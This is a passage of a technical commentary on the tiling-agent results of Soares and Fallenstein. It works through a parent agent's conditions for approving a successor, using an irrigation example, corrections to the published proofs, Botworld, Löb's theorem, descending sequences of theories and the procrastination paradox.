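By line (6), the left side of (12) equals E_oa[U], which is short for E[U | O = o, do(A := a)]. Substituting this into (12) gives the target theorem (1), so the parent may take action a.

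The printed proof has two typos. The right sides of (9) and of the unnumbered line just before it have E instead of E_oa. As printed, (9) would compare an expectation that depends on o and a with one that depends on neither, and (10), where the subscript returns, would not follow. The right side of (11) has π′_fb(o′) but should have π′_fb(O′), because the sum over o′ no longer appears there.

For the field, the quantities in line (9) are as follows.

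| Sensor reading | Probability | What the controller does | Expected utility | Expected utility of its fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | irrigates | 10 | 10 |
| Wet | 0.3 | leaves the water off if it finds a proof, otherwise irrigates | 8 or 1 | 1 |

The left side of (10) is therefore 9.4 or 7.3, and the right side is 7.3, well above the 3.8 of the parent's fallback.

### The successor's theorem is about the parent's expectations

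The inequality inside condition (2) uses E_oa, the parent's expectation given the parent's observation and action. A successor built on the pattern of (1) would instead prove

E[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)] ≥ E[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))],

with no reference to o or a. The two statements can disagree if the parent has seen something that the successor has not.

Suppose the parent has read a drought forecast that raises its probability of dry soil from 0.7 to 0.95, and the sensor is right 90 percent of the time. A controller that doesn't know about the forecast still starts from 0.7. It calculates that, on a "wet" reading, leaving the water off contributes 2.30 to expected utility and irrigating contributes 0.97, so it can prove that it should leave the water off. Given the forecast, leaving the water off contributes only 0.55 and irrigating contributes about 1.00, because the reading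 is more likely to be an error. The controller's proof is valid and its conclusion is true of its own expectations, but acting on it would leave the parent worse off. The parent calculates an expected utility of about 9.1 for a controller that follows the sensor and 9.55 for one that always irrigates.

Soares writes that the parent can prove condition (2) by inspecting the code of any successor that uses the suggester-verifier function with the same U. This is correct only if the successor's target theorem includes o and a. The parent knows both when it builds the successor, so it can write them into the code or arrange for the successor's observation to include them. The earlier paper by Fallenstein and Soares avoids the problem because its successor program takes an expected-utility function EU′ as an input, and the parent's theory relates EU′ to the parent's own expected utility. When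 Soares translates between the two papers, he defines EU′ using E_oa.

The inequalities that the successor proves must be about the parent's graph, probabilities and utility function. The theorem therefore assumes a shared world model, although this assumption is not listed separately among the four conditions.

### Permission to build

The conclusion is only that the parent may build the successor, not that this is the best thing the parent could do or that this successor is the best one available. Suppose the sensor now reduces utility by 3 units. The left side of condition (3) falls to 4.3, which is still more than 3.8, so the parent may build the controller. If the parent could also turn on the tap itself, it would get 7.3, with nothing deducted for the sensor, whereas the controller is worth 6.4 even if it makes perfect use of the sensor. Turning on the tap would also pass the verifier,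 so what the parent does depends on which of the two actions its suggester proposes.

The conditions can also rule out a purchase that would have paid off. If the sensor costs 4, then the successor's fallback is worth 3.3, so condition (3) fails and the parent cannot use these conditions to approve the purchase, even though a controller that found its proof would be worth 5.4. For any cost between 3.5 and 5.6, building is worthwhile if the controller finds the proof, but the parent cannot assume that it will, so it can credit the successor only with the value of its fallback. The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a proof of the target theorem, so the parent might still find another argument for building.

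The theorem also does not guarantee that the successor will improve on its fallback. A successor whose suggester always returns an error meets condition (2), because it always follows its fallback. To get a successor that does better, the parent has to choose a suggester likely to find useful proofs, and the four conditions do not help with that choice.

Soares shows that a proof of the target theorem exists whenever T proves the conditions, but the parent's suggester still has to produce it. Lines (6) to (12) are the same for every successor, so the suggester could keep them as a template and search only for proofs of the conditions.

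The argument holds for any kind of action a′. If the successor uses its action to program a third agent, the parent's conclusion still holds, because U covers everything that follows. To approve the third agent in the same way, the successor needs proofs in T′ of the four conditions, including that the third agent's theory is sound.

### Botworld

Soares gives Botworld as an example of an environment in which an agent could prove what it needs to. Botworld is a toy world that he and Fallenstein designed for studying agents that modify themselves. It is a grid of squares that changes in steps according to fixed rules, and its robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another.

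To turn a game of Botworld into a causal graph, Soares assigns a node to each square at each time and another to the square's partly updated state between one time and the next. A graph has a fixed set of nodes, but a robot may not exist until another robot builds it. He therefore lists all the processors in the world and creates a node for every combination of square, processor and time, so that a successor has a place in the graph before it is built. Each of these nodes describes the robot that uses that processor, if it is in that square at that time, and otherwise holds a null value. Further nodes represent the robot's input and the state of its processor after each tick.

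A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove condition (5) for two kinds of node. The first is the node with its own processor one step later, in the same square or a neighbouring one, which amounts to rewriting itself. The second is a node with a different processor in the same square, if the robot can build another robot around that processor. Soares adds that the structure of the graph is well suited to proofs of condition (3), though he does not work through one.

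Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build such an agent in software, with a computer checking every step of the reasoning. By January 2017 they had a formal version of Botworld, a design for the suggester-verifier agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. One difficulty was the size of the proofs the suggester had to supply. Each had to include definitions of Botworld, the utility function and the logical machinery for trusting a successor, and the time their software needed grew faster than the number of definitions. They thought a self-improving Botworld agent was possible but would take more effort than they had expected. They estimated four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools they were using.

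## When the attempt to build the successor may fail

Condition (5) requires the parent to prove that its action will certainly make the node A′ follow the policy π′. Few real machines could prove this about anything they build. Soares lists cosmic rays, unexpected failures and other agents trying to control A′ among the things that could make the attempt fail.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already described agents that can only propose their next version. What they call a space-embedded agent has its code in memory that the environment can overwrite. At each step, the agent computes a candidate for its next policy and passes it to the environment, which produces the policy that the agent runs. The environment may return the candidate unchanged or destroy the agent, or people may install code that the agent did not choose. Orseau and Ring warn that an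 agent that doesn't recognize this interference "may tend toward highly risky behaviors".

### Weighing failure against the successor's fallback

Soares keeps conditions (2) and (4), on the successor's code and on the soundness of its theory. He replaces (3) and (5) with one inequality:

T ⊢ P_oa[A′ ≠ π′(O′)] × E_oa[U | A′ ≠ π′(O′)] + P_oa[A′ = π′(O′)] × E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].  (13)

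The first product, which Soares abbreviates as E∗, is the probability of failure times the utility the parent expects after a failure. The second is the probability of success times the value of a successor that merely follows its fallback. Their sum must be at least the value of the parent's own fallback. If success is certain, E∗ is zero and (13) reduces to (3).

Suppose that installing the controller in the field can burst a pipe, which leaves a utility of −100 whatever the soil. This happens with probability 0.05, independently of the soil. As before, the controller has a free and accurate sensor and a fallback of always irrigating, and the parent's fallback of never irrigating is worth 3.8. If the controller finds the proof it needs on wet soil, the plan is worth

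0.95 × 9.4 + 0.05 × (−100) = 3.93,

so the parent would do well to build. But condition (13) credits the controller only with its fallback, which gives 0.95 × 7.3 − 5 = 1.935. The parent cannot use the condition to approve the plan.

| Probability of failure | Value if the controller finds its proof | Value that (13) credits | Does (13) hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.306 | 6.227 | yes |
| 0.03 | 6.118 | 4.081 | yes |
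| 0.05 | 3.930 | 1.935 | no |
| 0.06 | 2.836 | 0.862 | no |

Condition (13) is therefore sufficient but not necessary. For failure probabilities between about 3.3 and 5.1 percent, it blocks a plan that is better than the parent's fallback. This gap comes from the controller's unproven ability to find proofs, as it did when the sensor was expensive.

The harm a failure does matters as much as its probability. If a failed installation only left the water off, the left side of (13) would be an average of 7.3 and 3.8, and the condition would hold however often installation failed. But the parent must prove a lower bound on E∗, which requires it to quantify what happens when something it did not intend controls A′.

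### Lines (14) to (18)

The proof starts by dividing the value of building the successor into failure and success:

T ⊢ E_oa[U] = E∗ + P_oa[A′ = π′(O′)] × E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′(O′))].  (14)

For the field, this is 3.93 = −5 + 0.95 × 9.4. The next line splits the last factor by observation:

T ⊢ E_oa[U] = E∗ + P_oa[A′ = π′(O′)] × Σ_o′ P_oa[O′ = o′ | A′ = π′(O′)] × E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′(o′))].  (15)

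The printed version omits "O′ = o′" from the last expectation, here and in (16). Leaving the water off is worth 8 on wet soil but only 3.8 on average over both kinds of soil, so without the condition the sum for the field would be 0.7 × 7.3 + 0.3 × 3.8 = 6.25 instead of 9.4.

Line (16) replaces π′(o′) with π′_fb(o′), and the equality becomes "greater than or equal to". Line (9) supports this step because it holds for each observation separately, and so for any choice of weights. Soares cites line (10) instead, but (10) weights each observation by its overall probability, whereas (16) weights it by its probability given success.

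Line (17) turns the sum back into a single expectation:

T ⊢ E_oa[U] ≥ E∗ + P_oa[A′ = π′(O′)] × E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))].  (17)

The right side of (17) is the left side of (13), so the parent can conclude

T ⊢ E_oa[U] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))],  (18)

which is the target theorem. With a failure probability of 0.05, line (17) is true for the field (3.93 ≥ 1.935), but (13) is false and the proof stops there.

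### When success carries news

Soares describes line (14) as a simple expansion on whether installation succeeds. The correct expansion is

E_oa[U] = E∗ + P_oa[A′ = π′(O′)] × E_oa[U | A′ = π′(O′)].

Its last factor averages utility over only the cases in which installation succeeds. The last factor in (14) averages over all cases, with A′ forced to follow π′ even where installation would have failed. The two averages agree if nothing affects both the success of installation and utility, which is an unstated assumption of line (14).

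Suppose the controller is powered by a wind turbine that turns only in a storm, so installation succeeds in a storm and fails otherwise. A storm has probability 0.5. Once the parent has started on the plan, utility is 0 in a storm and 1 in calm weather, whatever anyone does at A′, so the plan's expected utility is 0.5. In line (14), failure contributes E∗ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Forcing A′ to follow π′ would not change the weather, so the last factor is 0.5 and success contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula therefore gives 0.75 instead of 0.5.

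The left side of (13) is also 0.75, because the controller's policy and its fallback are equally useless. If the parent's fallback is to sell the field for a guaranteed 0.6, condition (13) holds, and the parent gives up 0.6 for a plan worth 0.5.

The formula can also underestimate a plan's value. If installation succeeded only in calm weather, the formula would give 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the same plan, and a parent with a fallback worth 0.3 could not approve it. The simpler theorem avoids the problem because a success that was certain gives no information about the weather.

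The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls an influence like the storm a latent common cause when the modeller has left it out of the graph. Soares's list of hazards suggests that common causes will be frequent. For example, an intruder who can seize the controller can probably damage the crop as well.

Even a fault unrelated to the soil can make line (14) inaccurate, because the formula counts any case where A′ = π′(O′) as a success. Suppose the only risk is that the valve jams open, with probability 0.05. On dry soil the controller would have opened it anyway, so the jam counts as a success, which makes successes slightly more common on dry soil. The plan is worth 9.295, but line (14) gives 9.274.

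### The error value of Fallenstein and Soares

The earlier paper by Fallenstein and Soares avoids this mistake because it assumes the expansion instead of deriving it. In their model, the agent next either makes an observation o′ or meets an error value, ∗. The error value means that the "Cartesian boundary" between agent and environment has broken down, so the agent can no longer be described as receiving an observation and carrying out the matching action.

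P′(o′) is the probability of observing o′ next, and P′(∗) is the probability of a breakdown. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after seeing o. EU′(o′, a′) is the corresponding quantity for the next step, and EU′∗ is the expected utility after a breakdown. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the parent's theory proves

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) × EU′∗ + Σ_o′ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

They also require it to prove the ancestor of condition (13):

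P′(∗) × EU′∗ + Σ_o′ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

In the turbine example, the controller observes something only if there is a storm, so EU′ is 0 for every observation and action. P′(∗) is 0.5 and EU′∗ is 1. The total is 0.5, which is correct.

Soares translates these terms into the language of the graph:

- EU′(o′, a′) = E_oa[U | A′ = π′(O′), O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)]
- EU′∗ = E_oa[U | A′ ≠ π′(O′)]
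- P′(o′) = P_oa[O′ = o′ | A′ = π′(O′)]
- P′(∗) = P_oa[A′ ≠ π′(O′)]

His proof differs from the earlier one, although he writes that the two are precisely the same. His EU′ assumes that installation has succeeded, whereas the expectations in lines (14) to (17) do not, and this extra assumption repairs the argument.

The definition of P′ also needs correcting. With a 5 percent risk of a burst pipe, P′(dry) is 0.7, P′(wet) is 0.3 and P′(∗) is 0.05, which add up to 1.05. P′(o′) should be the probability that installation succeeds and the successor observes o′. The three values are then 0.665, 0.285 and 0.05, and the plan gets its correct value of 3.93.

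### Why the repair needs a counterfactual

Soares's formula for EU′ fails if it describes an ordinary intervention. After do(A′ := a′), the node A′ equals a′, so the condition A′ = π′(O′) holds only if π′ prescribes a′. For any other action, the condition is never satisfied, so the expectation is undefined. But EU′ has to cover other actions, because it is used to compare the successor's choice with its fallback.

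The formula makes sense if the condition describes what actually happened and the intervention describes what might have happened instead. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) study questions of this form in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*. In one of their examples, a patient has taken a painful dose of a serum and wonders what the chances of recovery would have been with a lower dose. The patient cannot rely on a randomized trial of the lower dose, because people whose doctors thought they needed the full dose may respond differently. Shpitser and Pearl explain that every quantity in an ordinary expression with a do-operation belongs to the same hypothetical world. The patient's question involves two worlds, one with each dose.

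Let U_a′ be the utility that would have resulted if something had set A′ to a′. The definition should then be

EU′(o′, a′) = E_oa[U_a′ | O′ = o′, A′ = π′(O′)].

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the standard procedure for evaluating such an expression, which has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. The steps apply to the turbine as follows.

1. Abduction: update the chance factors on what happened. The installation succeeded, so there is a storm.
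2. Action: set A′ to a′ and leave the other mechanisms alone.
3. Prediction: compute the result. In a storm, utility is 0.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that an ordinary intervention omits the abduction step. Line (14) also omits it, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.5.

With the new definition, the proof becomes short. Whenever installation succeeds and the successor sees o′, A′ already equals π′(o′), so by the composition axiom setting it to π′(o′) changes nothing. This gives

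E_oa[U] = E∗ + Σ_o′ P_oa[O′ = o′, A′ = π′(O′)] × EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

If the successor's proofs show that EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) for each o′, the parent can replace π′ with π′_fb and apply the corrected version of (13).

The successor must therefore prove something different from what condition (2) requires. Suppose a controller has no sensor, its fallback is never to irrigate, and it is mounted on a stake that workers can drive only into wet soil. Averaged over wet and dry soil, irrigating is worth 7.3 and not irrigating is worth 3.8, so under condition (2) the controller can prove that it should irrigate. But it only ever runs on wet soil, where irrigating is worth 1 and not irrigating is worth 8. If its target theorem uses EU′, it must compare these wet-soil values, so it doesn't irrigate.

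The repair also requires more of the parent's world model. According to the textbook, answers to counterfactual questions depend strongly on how chance enters each mechanism, so a graph with the right arrows and the right effects of interventions may not settle them. Shpitser and Pearl turn the question back into one about an intervention by adding a copy of the treatment node that has the same parents, including unobserved ones, and no children. Intervening on the original doesn't affect the copy, so the copy keeps the value the original would have had without the intervention. In the field, a copy of A′ would show whether the turbine had power. It can still be impossible to estimate the answer from data, even in graphs where the data are enough to estimate the effect of the plain intervention. But a parent whose model includes the storm and the turbine can calculate the answer from the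 model.

### Leaving a margin

A cruder condition does without counterfactuals. Suppose the parent can prove that utility always lies between m and M and that installation fails with probability at most ε. When installation succeeds, the actual outcome is the same as if an intervention had made A′ follow π′. When it fails, the two differ by at most M − m. Line (11), which does not depend on condition (5), shows that π′ is worth at least as much as the successor's fallback under intervention. Therefore

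E_oa[U] ≥ E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] − ε × (M − m).

The parent can build if condition (3) holds with a margin of ε × (M − m), even if a storm or an intruder affects both installation and utility. For the turbine, the margin is 0.5 and the guaranteed value is 0, so the parent keeps its 0.6. For the field, utilities run from −100 to 10, and the parent can approve the controller if the probability of a burst pipe is at most 3.18 percent, compared with 3.26 percent under condition (13). Fallenstein and Soares restrict utilities to the range from 0 to 1, so in their model the margin is just ε. The method is of little use when the worst outcome is extremely bad, because then even a tiny ε requires a large margin.

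### Botworld as a graph

Soares writes that some robots in Botworld, his grid world, could prove condition (13) too. *Exploring Botworld*, a guide to the software, presents Botworld as a tool for examining how different agent designs handle awkward situations, such as having their source code read. In each step, the robots' commands take effect, and then each robot receives its input and computes its next command. The graph has five kinds of node, with (x, y) denoting a square, p a processor and t a time.

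| Node | Contents | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| S(x, y, t) | the square | E(x, y, t − 1) |
| E(x, y, t) | the square between the two phases | S(x, y, t), and robots in this and neighbouring squares |
| O(x, y, p, t) | the input of the robot using p | E(x, y, t) |
| R′(x, y, p, t, n) | that robot after n ticks of computation | at n = 0, its input and the R nodes for p in this and neighbouring squares; afterwards, the previous tick |
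| R(x, y, p, t) | the robot using p at the start of the step | the last tick of the step before |

Every arrow leads to a later stage, so the graph has no cycles. With 100 squares, five processors running 100 ticks per step, and 20 steps, the graph has more than a million nodes, and nearly all of them hold the null value.

*Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) contains the program itself, which shows how one robot programs another. The builder issues a Build command that lists parts lying in its square and the initial contents of the new robot's memory. The parts must include exactly one frame and one processor, and can include any number of memory registers. If the command succeeds, the new robot starts computing within the same step. No command reprograms another robot in place. However, a robot can destroy another, leaving its parts on the ground with their registers empty, and later build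 a new robot around the same processor. A robot rewrites itself by changing its own registers, one of which holds its program.

A robot's Build command has no effect if another robot tries to pick up or build with one of the same parts in the same step. If a register is too small for its intended contents, it ends up empty. A robot that rewrites itself may not survive the step, since another robot in its square can destroy it if it has no shield and stays where it is. To prove condition (5) when other robots are nearby, a robot has to know what they will do as well as the rules. Soares treats knowing the rules as enough.

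Rival robots are also common causes of the kind that makes line (14) inaccurate. In Botworld games, a player's score is the value of the items carried by robots in the player's home square. A rival that grabs a part and interrupts a Build command may also carry off valuable cargo. Line (14) counts the lost cargo in E∗ and then counts some of it again in the success term, which averages over cases with and without the rival. The printed condition would therefore undervalue building.

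The graph also seems to lack an arrow from the E node to the new robot's first tick. The only route from a builder to a new robot with a different processor runs through the new robot's input node. In the published program, that input lists the frame and inventory of each robot in the square but not the memory that the builder specified. Adding the arrow would carry the new robot's program to it without creating a cycle.

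Soares does not work through an action for which (13) holds, or prove the other conditions in detail for Botworld. Condition (4) does not depend on Botworld, since it concerns only what the parent's theory can prove about the successor's theory.

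## Whether a parent can trust the successor's proofs

In the proof of the tiling theorem, condition (4), the reflection schema, lets the parent pass from "T′ proves this inequality" to "this inequality is true". Fallenstein and Soares show that using the parent's own theory T as the successor's theory T′ makes T inconsistent. T would otherwise be the obvious choice, because a parent that redesigns its search or its sensors would normally expect to leave its mathematics unchanged.

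### Why T′ cannot equal T

The schema has to hold for every formula φ(n), including formulas that do not mention n. If φ is "0 = 1", the schema becomes

T ⊢ □_T′⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1.

T also proves that 0 does not equal 1, so T proves that T′ has no proof of "0 = 1". An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including "0 = 1", so T has in effect proved that T′ is consistent. If T′ is T, then T has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory can do this if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The diagonal lemma, a standard technique for constructing self-referential sentences, can produce a theory that satisfies condition (4) with T′ = T. But any such theory proves every sentence, so an agent that used it could justify any action.

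Alternating between two theories does not help. Suppose T proves that T′ is consistent and T′ proves that T is consistent. One can argue within T that if T were inconsistent, T′ would prove this by verifying the contradiction. T′ would then be inconsistent, because it also proves that T is consistent. But T proves that T′ is consistent, so T proves its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, note that the same holds for a circle of theories of any length.

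The proof of the tiling theorem uses the schema for only one formula, the inequality that the successor proves, so a parent might hope to assume it for that formula alone. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out:

If T ⊢ □_T⌜φ⌝ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Gödel's theorem is the case in which φ is "0 = 1". Writing □ for □_T, the proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about provability:

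- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- (b) T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- (c) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The proof also needs a sentence λ that T proves equivalent to □λ → φ, and the diagonal lemma guarantees that one exists. In words, λ means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". The proof has five steps.

1. T proves that λ implies □λ → φ. By (a) and (b), T ⊢ □λ → (□□λ → □φ).
2. By (c), □λ implies □□λ, so T ⊢ □λ → □φ.
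3. By assumption, T ⊢ □φ → φ. Therefore T ⊢ □λ → φ.
4. T proves that λ is equivalent to the sentence just derived, so T ⊢ λ.
5. By (a), T ⊢ □λ, and step 3 then gives T ⊢ φ.

If a parent assumed the schema for the successor's inequality, T would prove the absurd result that, for every observation, every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. In the field example, T would prove that leaving dry soil unwatered, which is worth 2, is at least as good as irrigating it, which is worth 10.

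A parent with a consistent theory T can calculate that dry soil needs water, but it cannot rule out that a controller using T has a proof that dry soil doesn't. Such a proof would make T inconsistent, so ruling it out would amount to proving T consistent. The parent could run the controller on a "dry" reading and watch it irrigate, but then it would be predicting the controller's choices one by one. More generally, Löb's theorem shows that T proves an instance of its reflection schema, "if T proves φ, then φ", only when T already proves φ. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proofs only where it could have found proofs itself.

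### A countdown of weaker theories

The parent can use condition (4) if the successor's theory is weaker than its own. Fallenstein and Soares start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as T0. T1 is T0 plus the reflection schema for T0, T2 is T1 plus the schema for T1, and so on. All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which set theorists also assume to show that ZFC is consistent.

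An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0 and cannot approve another successor this way. Starting with T1000 allows more rewrites, but the builders must still fix the number in advance. An agent that uses all the theories T0, T1, T2 and so on combined into one can approve a successor that uses any of them, but its first rewrite then fixes how many more there can be.

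Another response is to keep trust out of the formal theory. *Escaping the Loebian obstacle*, a LessWrong post, argues that an agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that its theory is sound, even though the theory cannot prove it. According to the post, this belief extends to proofs by any other agent in the same theory, which removes the obstacle. The belief does justify trusting a successor that acts only on proofs in T0. But a parent that uses the belief to approve a successor is reasoning in something like T1. A successor with the same design would also reason this way, and the parent's belief that T0 is sound does not justify trusting that reasoning. The belief therefore makes the countdown one step longer but does not prevent it from ending.

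### An endless sequence of sound theories

Another remedy is to number the theories upwards, so that the agent never runs out of them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the full reflection schema for the next. But the theories are unsound, so an agent that uses them may act on false statements and do harm.

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, reports a repair that he and Paul Christiano worked out at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Call the new theories S0, S1, S2 and so on. Each consists of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and one extra axiom:

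S_n = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(S_{n+1})).

Con(S_{n+1}) means that S_{n+1} is consistent, and ψ(n) means that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, PA can decode n and check whether ψ(n) holds. If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) always holds, so each S_n proves that S_{n+1} is consistent.

Fallenstein's proof that the theories are consistent depends on the condition ψ(n). Working inside ZFC, he supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. For the smallest number n that encodes a contradiction, ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of S_n has no effect and S_n is equivalent to PA. The theory before it is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on back to S0. ZFC proves that every theory built this way is consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, S0 is consistent, or equivalently that if S0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

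If S0 were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so S0 is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are then consistent too, because if S_{n+1} contained a contradiction, S_n would prove both that S_{n+1} is inconsistent and that it is consistent. All the extra axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound.

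Consistency is much weaker than the full schema, but it is enough for Π1 statements. These have the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where ψ is now any property that a program can decide for given numbers k and ℓ. If S_{n+1} proved a false Π1 statement, some number ℓ would be a counterexample. S_{n+1} could verify the counterexample by computation, so it would contradict itself. S_n can carry out this argument, so it proves the reflection schema for S_{n+1} restricted to Π1 statements. Fallenstein gives the example of the goal of never destroying the world, which can be put as a Π1 statement if a program could decide whether the world has been destroyed before any given time. The argument does not cover statements such as "the button will be pressed at some time", because no finite check can refute such a statement if it is false.

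Łełyk and Walsh describe increasing degrees of this kind of trust. Their hierarchy starts with consistency and continues with stronger properties called 1-consistency, 2-consistency and so on, each equivalent to soundness for a wider class of statements than the one before.

| Each theory has this property and proves that the next has it | Statements for which the next theory is then sound | Can a program list an infinite sequence of such theories? |
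|---|---|---|
| Consistency | for every x, … | yes |
| 1-consistency | for every x there is a y such that … | yes |
| 2-consistency | for every x there is a y such that, for every z, … | no |

The last row is a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh. It implies that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence had to be unsound, because the full schema includes 2-consistency. Łełyk and Walsh construct sequences for the stronger properties with definitions too complicated for a program to list, but it is unclear how an agent could use such a sequence to write its successor's axioms.

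For the sequences that exist, PA proves for each particular n that S_n proves the consistency of S_{n+1}, but it does not prove this for all n at once. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that the same is true of every computable sequence of this kind. A parent can therefore approve its successor without having a proof in PA that the chain of approvals will continue. Łełyk and Walsh add that known sequences generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories.

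Each successor also loses some theorems. S_n proves everything S_{n+1} proves, and also that S_{n+1} is consistent, which S_{n+1} cannot prove. Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by an ordinal, a kind of number that cannot decrease forever, so from some point on, all successors must have theories of the same strength.

### Putting expected utility into a form the successor can prove

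To use Fallenstein's sequence, the parent needs a target theorem that is a Π1 statement. Fallenstein and Soares get one by dividing expected utility among time steps. EU(o, a, t) is the expected utility received at step t if the agent sees o and takes a now, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Discount factors γ_t, which add up to a finite number c, give later steps less weight. The new target theorem is

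Σ_t γ_t × EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ_t γ_t × EU(o, π_fb(o), t),

with both sums running over all future steps. Nobody can check infinite sums term by term, but the theorem is equivalent to a statement about finite ones. For all whole numbers r and s,

Σ_{t≤r} γ_t × EU(o, a, t) + Σ_{t>r} γ_t ≥ Σ_{t≤s} γ_t × EU(o, π_fb(o), t).

The left side counts the proposed action's utility up to step r and assumes the maximum of 1 at every later step, so it is an upper bound on the action's total utility. The right side counts the fallback's utility up to step s and assumes zero after that, so it is a lower bound on the fallback's total. If the action is at least as good as the fallback, no upper bound is less than any lower bound. If the action is worse, the bounds eventually get close enough to the true totals that an upper bound falls below a lower bound.

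As an invented example, let the discount factors be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The fallback yields 0.4 at every step. Two proposed actions each yield nothing at step 0, while the agent is building. After that, the good one yields 0.9 at every step and the bad one yields 0.6.

| Counting up to step | Ceiling, good action | Ceiling, bad action | Floor, fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
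| 1 | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| All steps | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

At step 3, the upper bound on the bad action's expected utility is below the lower bound on the fallback's, so a finite calculation refutes the claim that the bad action is at least as good as the fallback. A theory that proved this claim would be inconsistent.

A program can check the inequality for any given r and s if the utilities, the discount factors and c are rational numbers that it can compute. It can compute the infinite sum on the left as c minus the factors already counted. The target theorem is then a Π1 statement, and an agent using S_n can prove that if its successor proves such a theorem in S_{n+1}, the theorem is true. Fallenstein and Soares say this leads to a result like their earlier one, but omit the details for lack of space. The agent never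 has to run the program that computes the utilities, which may be far too slow.

### The procrastination paradox

A parent that trusts its successor too readily can put off a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

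The argument is easy to formalize if T′ = T and condition (4) holds. Pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback. Waiting has whatever utility the agent's own policy will get at the next step. If the agent presses at that step, it gets 1. If it waits, it must have a proof in T that waiting is worth at least 1, and by condition (4) this is true. T therefore proves that waiting is worth at least 1, which is the target theorem for waiting. But the agent can use this argument at every step and so never press. The definition then only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, which any number satisfies.

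If the agent uses ZFC at every step, it can't show that waiting is safe, because ZFC doesn't prove its own reflection schema. The agent therefore follows its fallback and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle, which stops the agent from approving harmless rewrites, also stops it from procrastinating. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing back the procrastination paradox.

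The remedies differ in whether they let an agent put off pressing the button forever. With the countdown, an agent that starts with T7 can wait seven times but must press the button when it reaches T0. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a workshop summary on LessWrong, reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless sequence, known as Marcello's Waterfall, allows the agent to wait forever. A version called the Consistency Waterfall avoids both problems. Fallenstein's theories block the argument for waiting because "the button will be pressed at some time" is not a Π1 statement, so an agent cannot rely on its successor's proof of it.

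Discounting also blocks the procrastination paradox, but it rules out some goals that people can state easily. If the utility at each step depends only on what has happened so far, pressing the button at a very late step must be worth almost the same as never pressing it. Unlike the agent in the story, an agent with discounted utility therefore cannot be indifferent to when the button is pressed, and it has a reason to press now.

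### Notebooks, copies and rewriting at every step

The workshop summary also describes cases that existing remedies handle badly. In one, an agent running out of memory proves a difficult theorem and records it in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem but, by Löb's theorem, not that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should treat "I proved φ", or "I proved that I proved φ", as φ when deciding how to act. This solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle.

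In another case, an agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose action a. Copying that choice would save time, but the agent cannot trust a proof in its own theory. A commenter objected that an agent willing to copy could be made to do anything. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to take action a, it would infer that a was safe and take it, even though nobody had checked. The summary was then amended to require that the copy had reached the decision on its own.

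The waterfalls also require a new theory at each step. An agent using S_n can trust a successor that uses S_{n+1}, but it cannot trust itself a moment later, so it has a reason to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. The summary calls this undesirable. Parametric polymorphism, a method from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only for some of its goals and only for future decisions. Such an agent can keep its code unchanged, but it still cannot imitate the copy's present choice.

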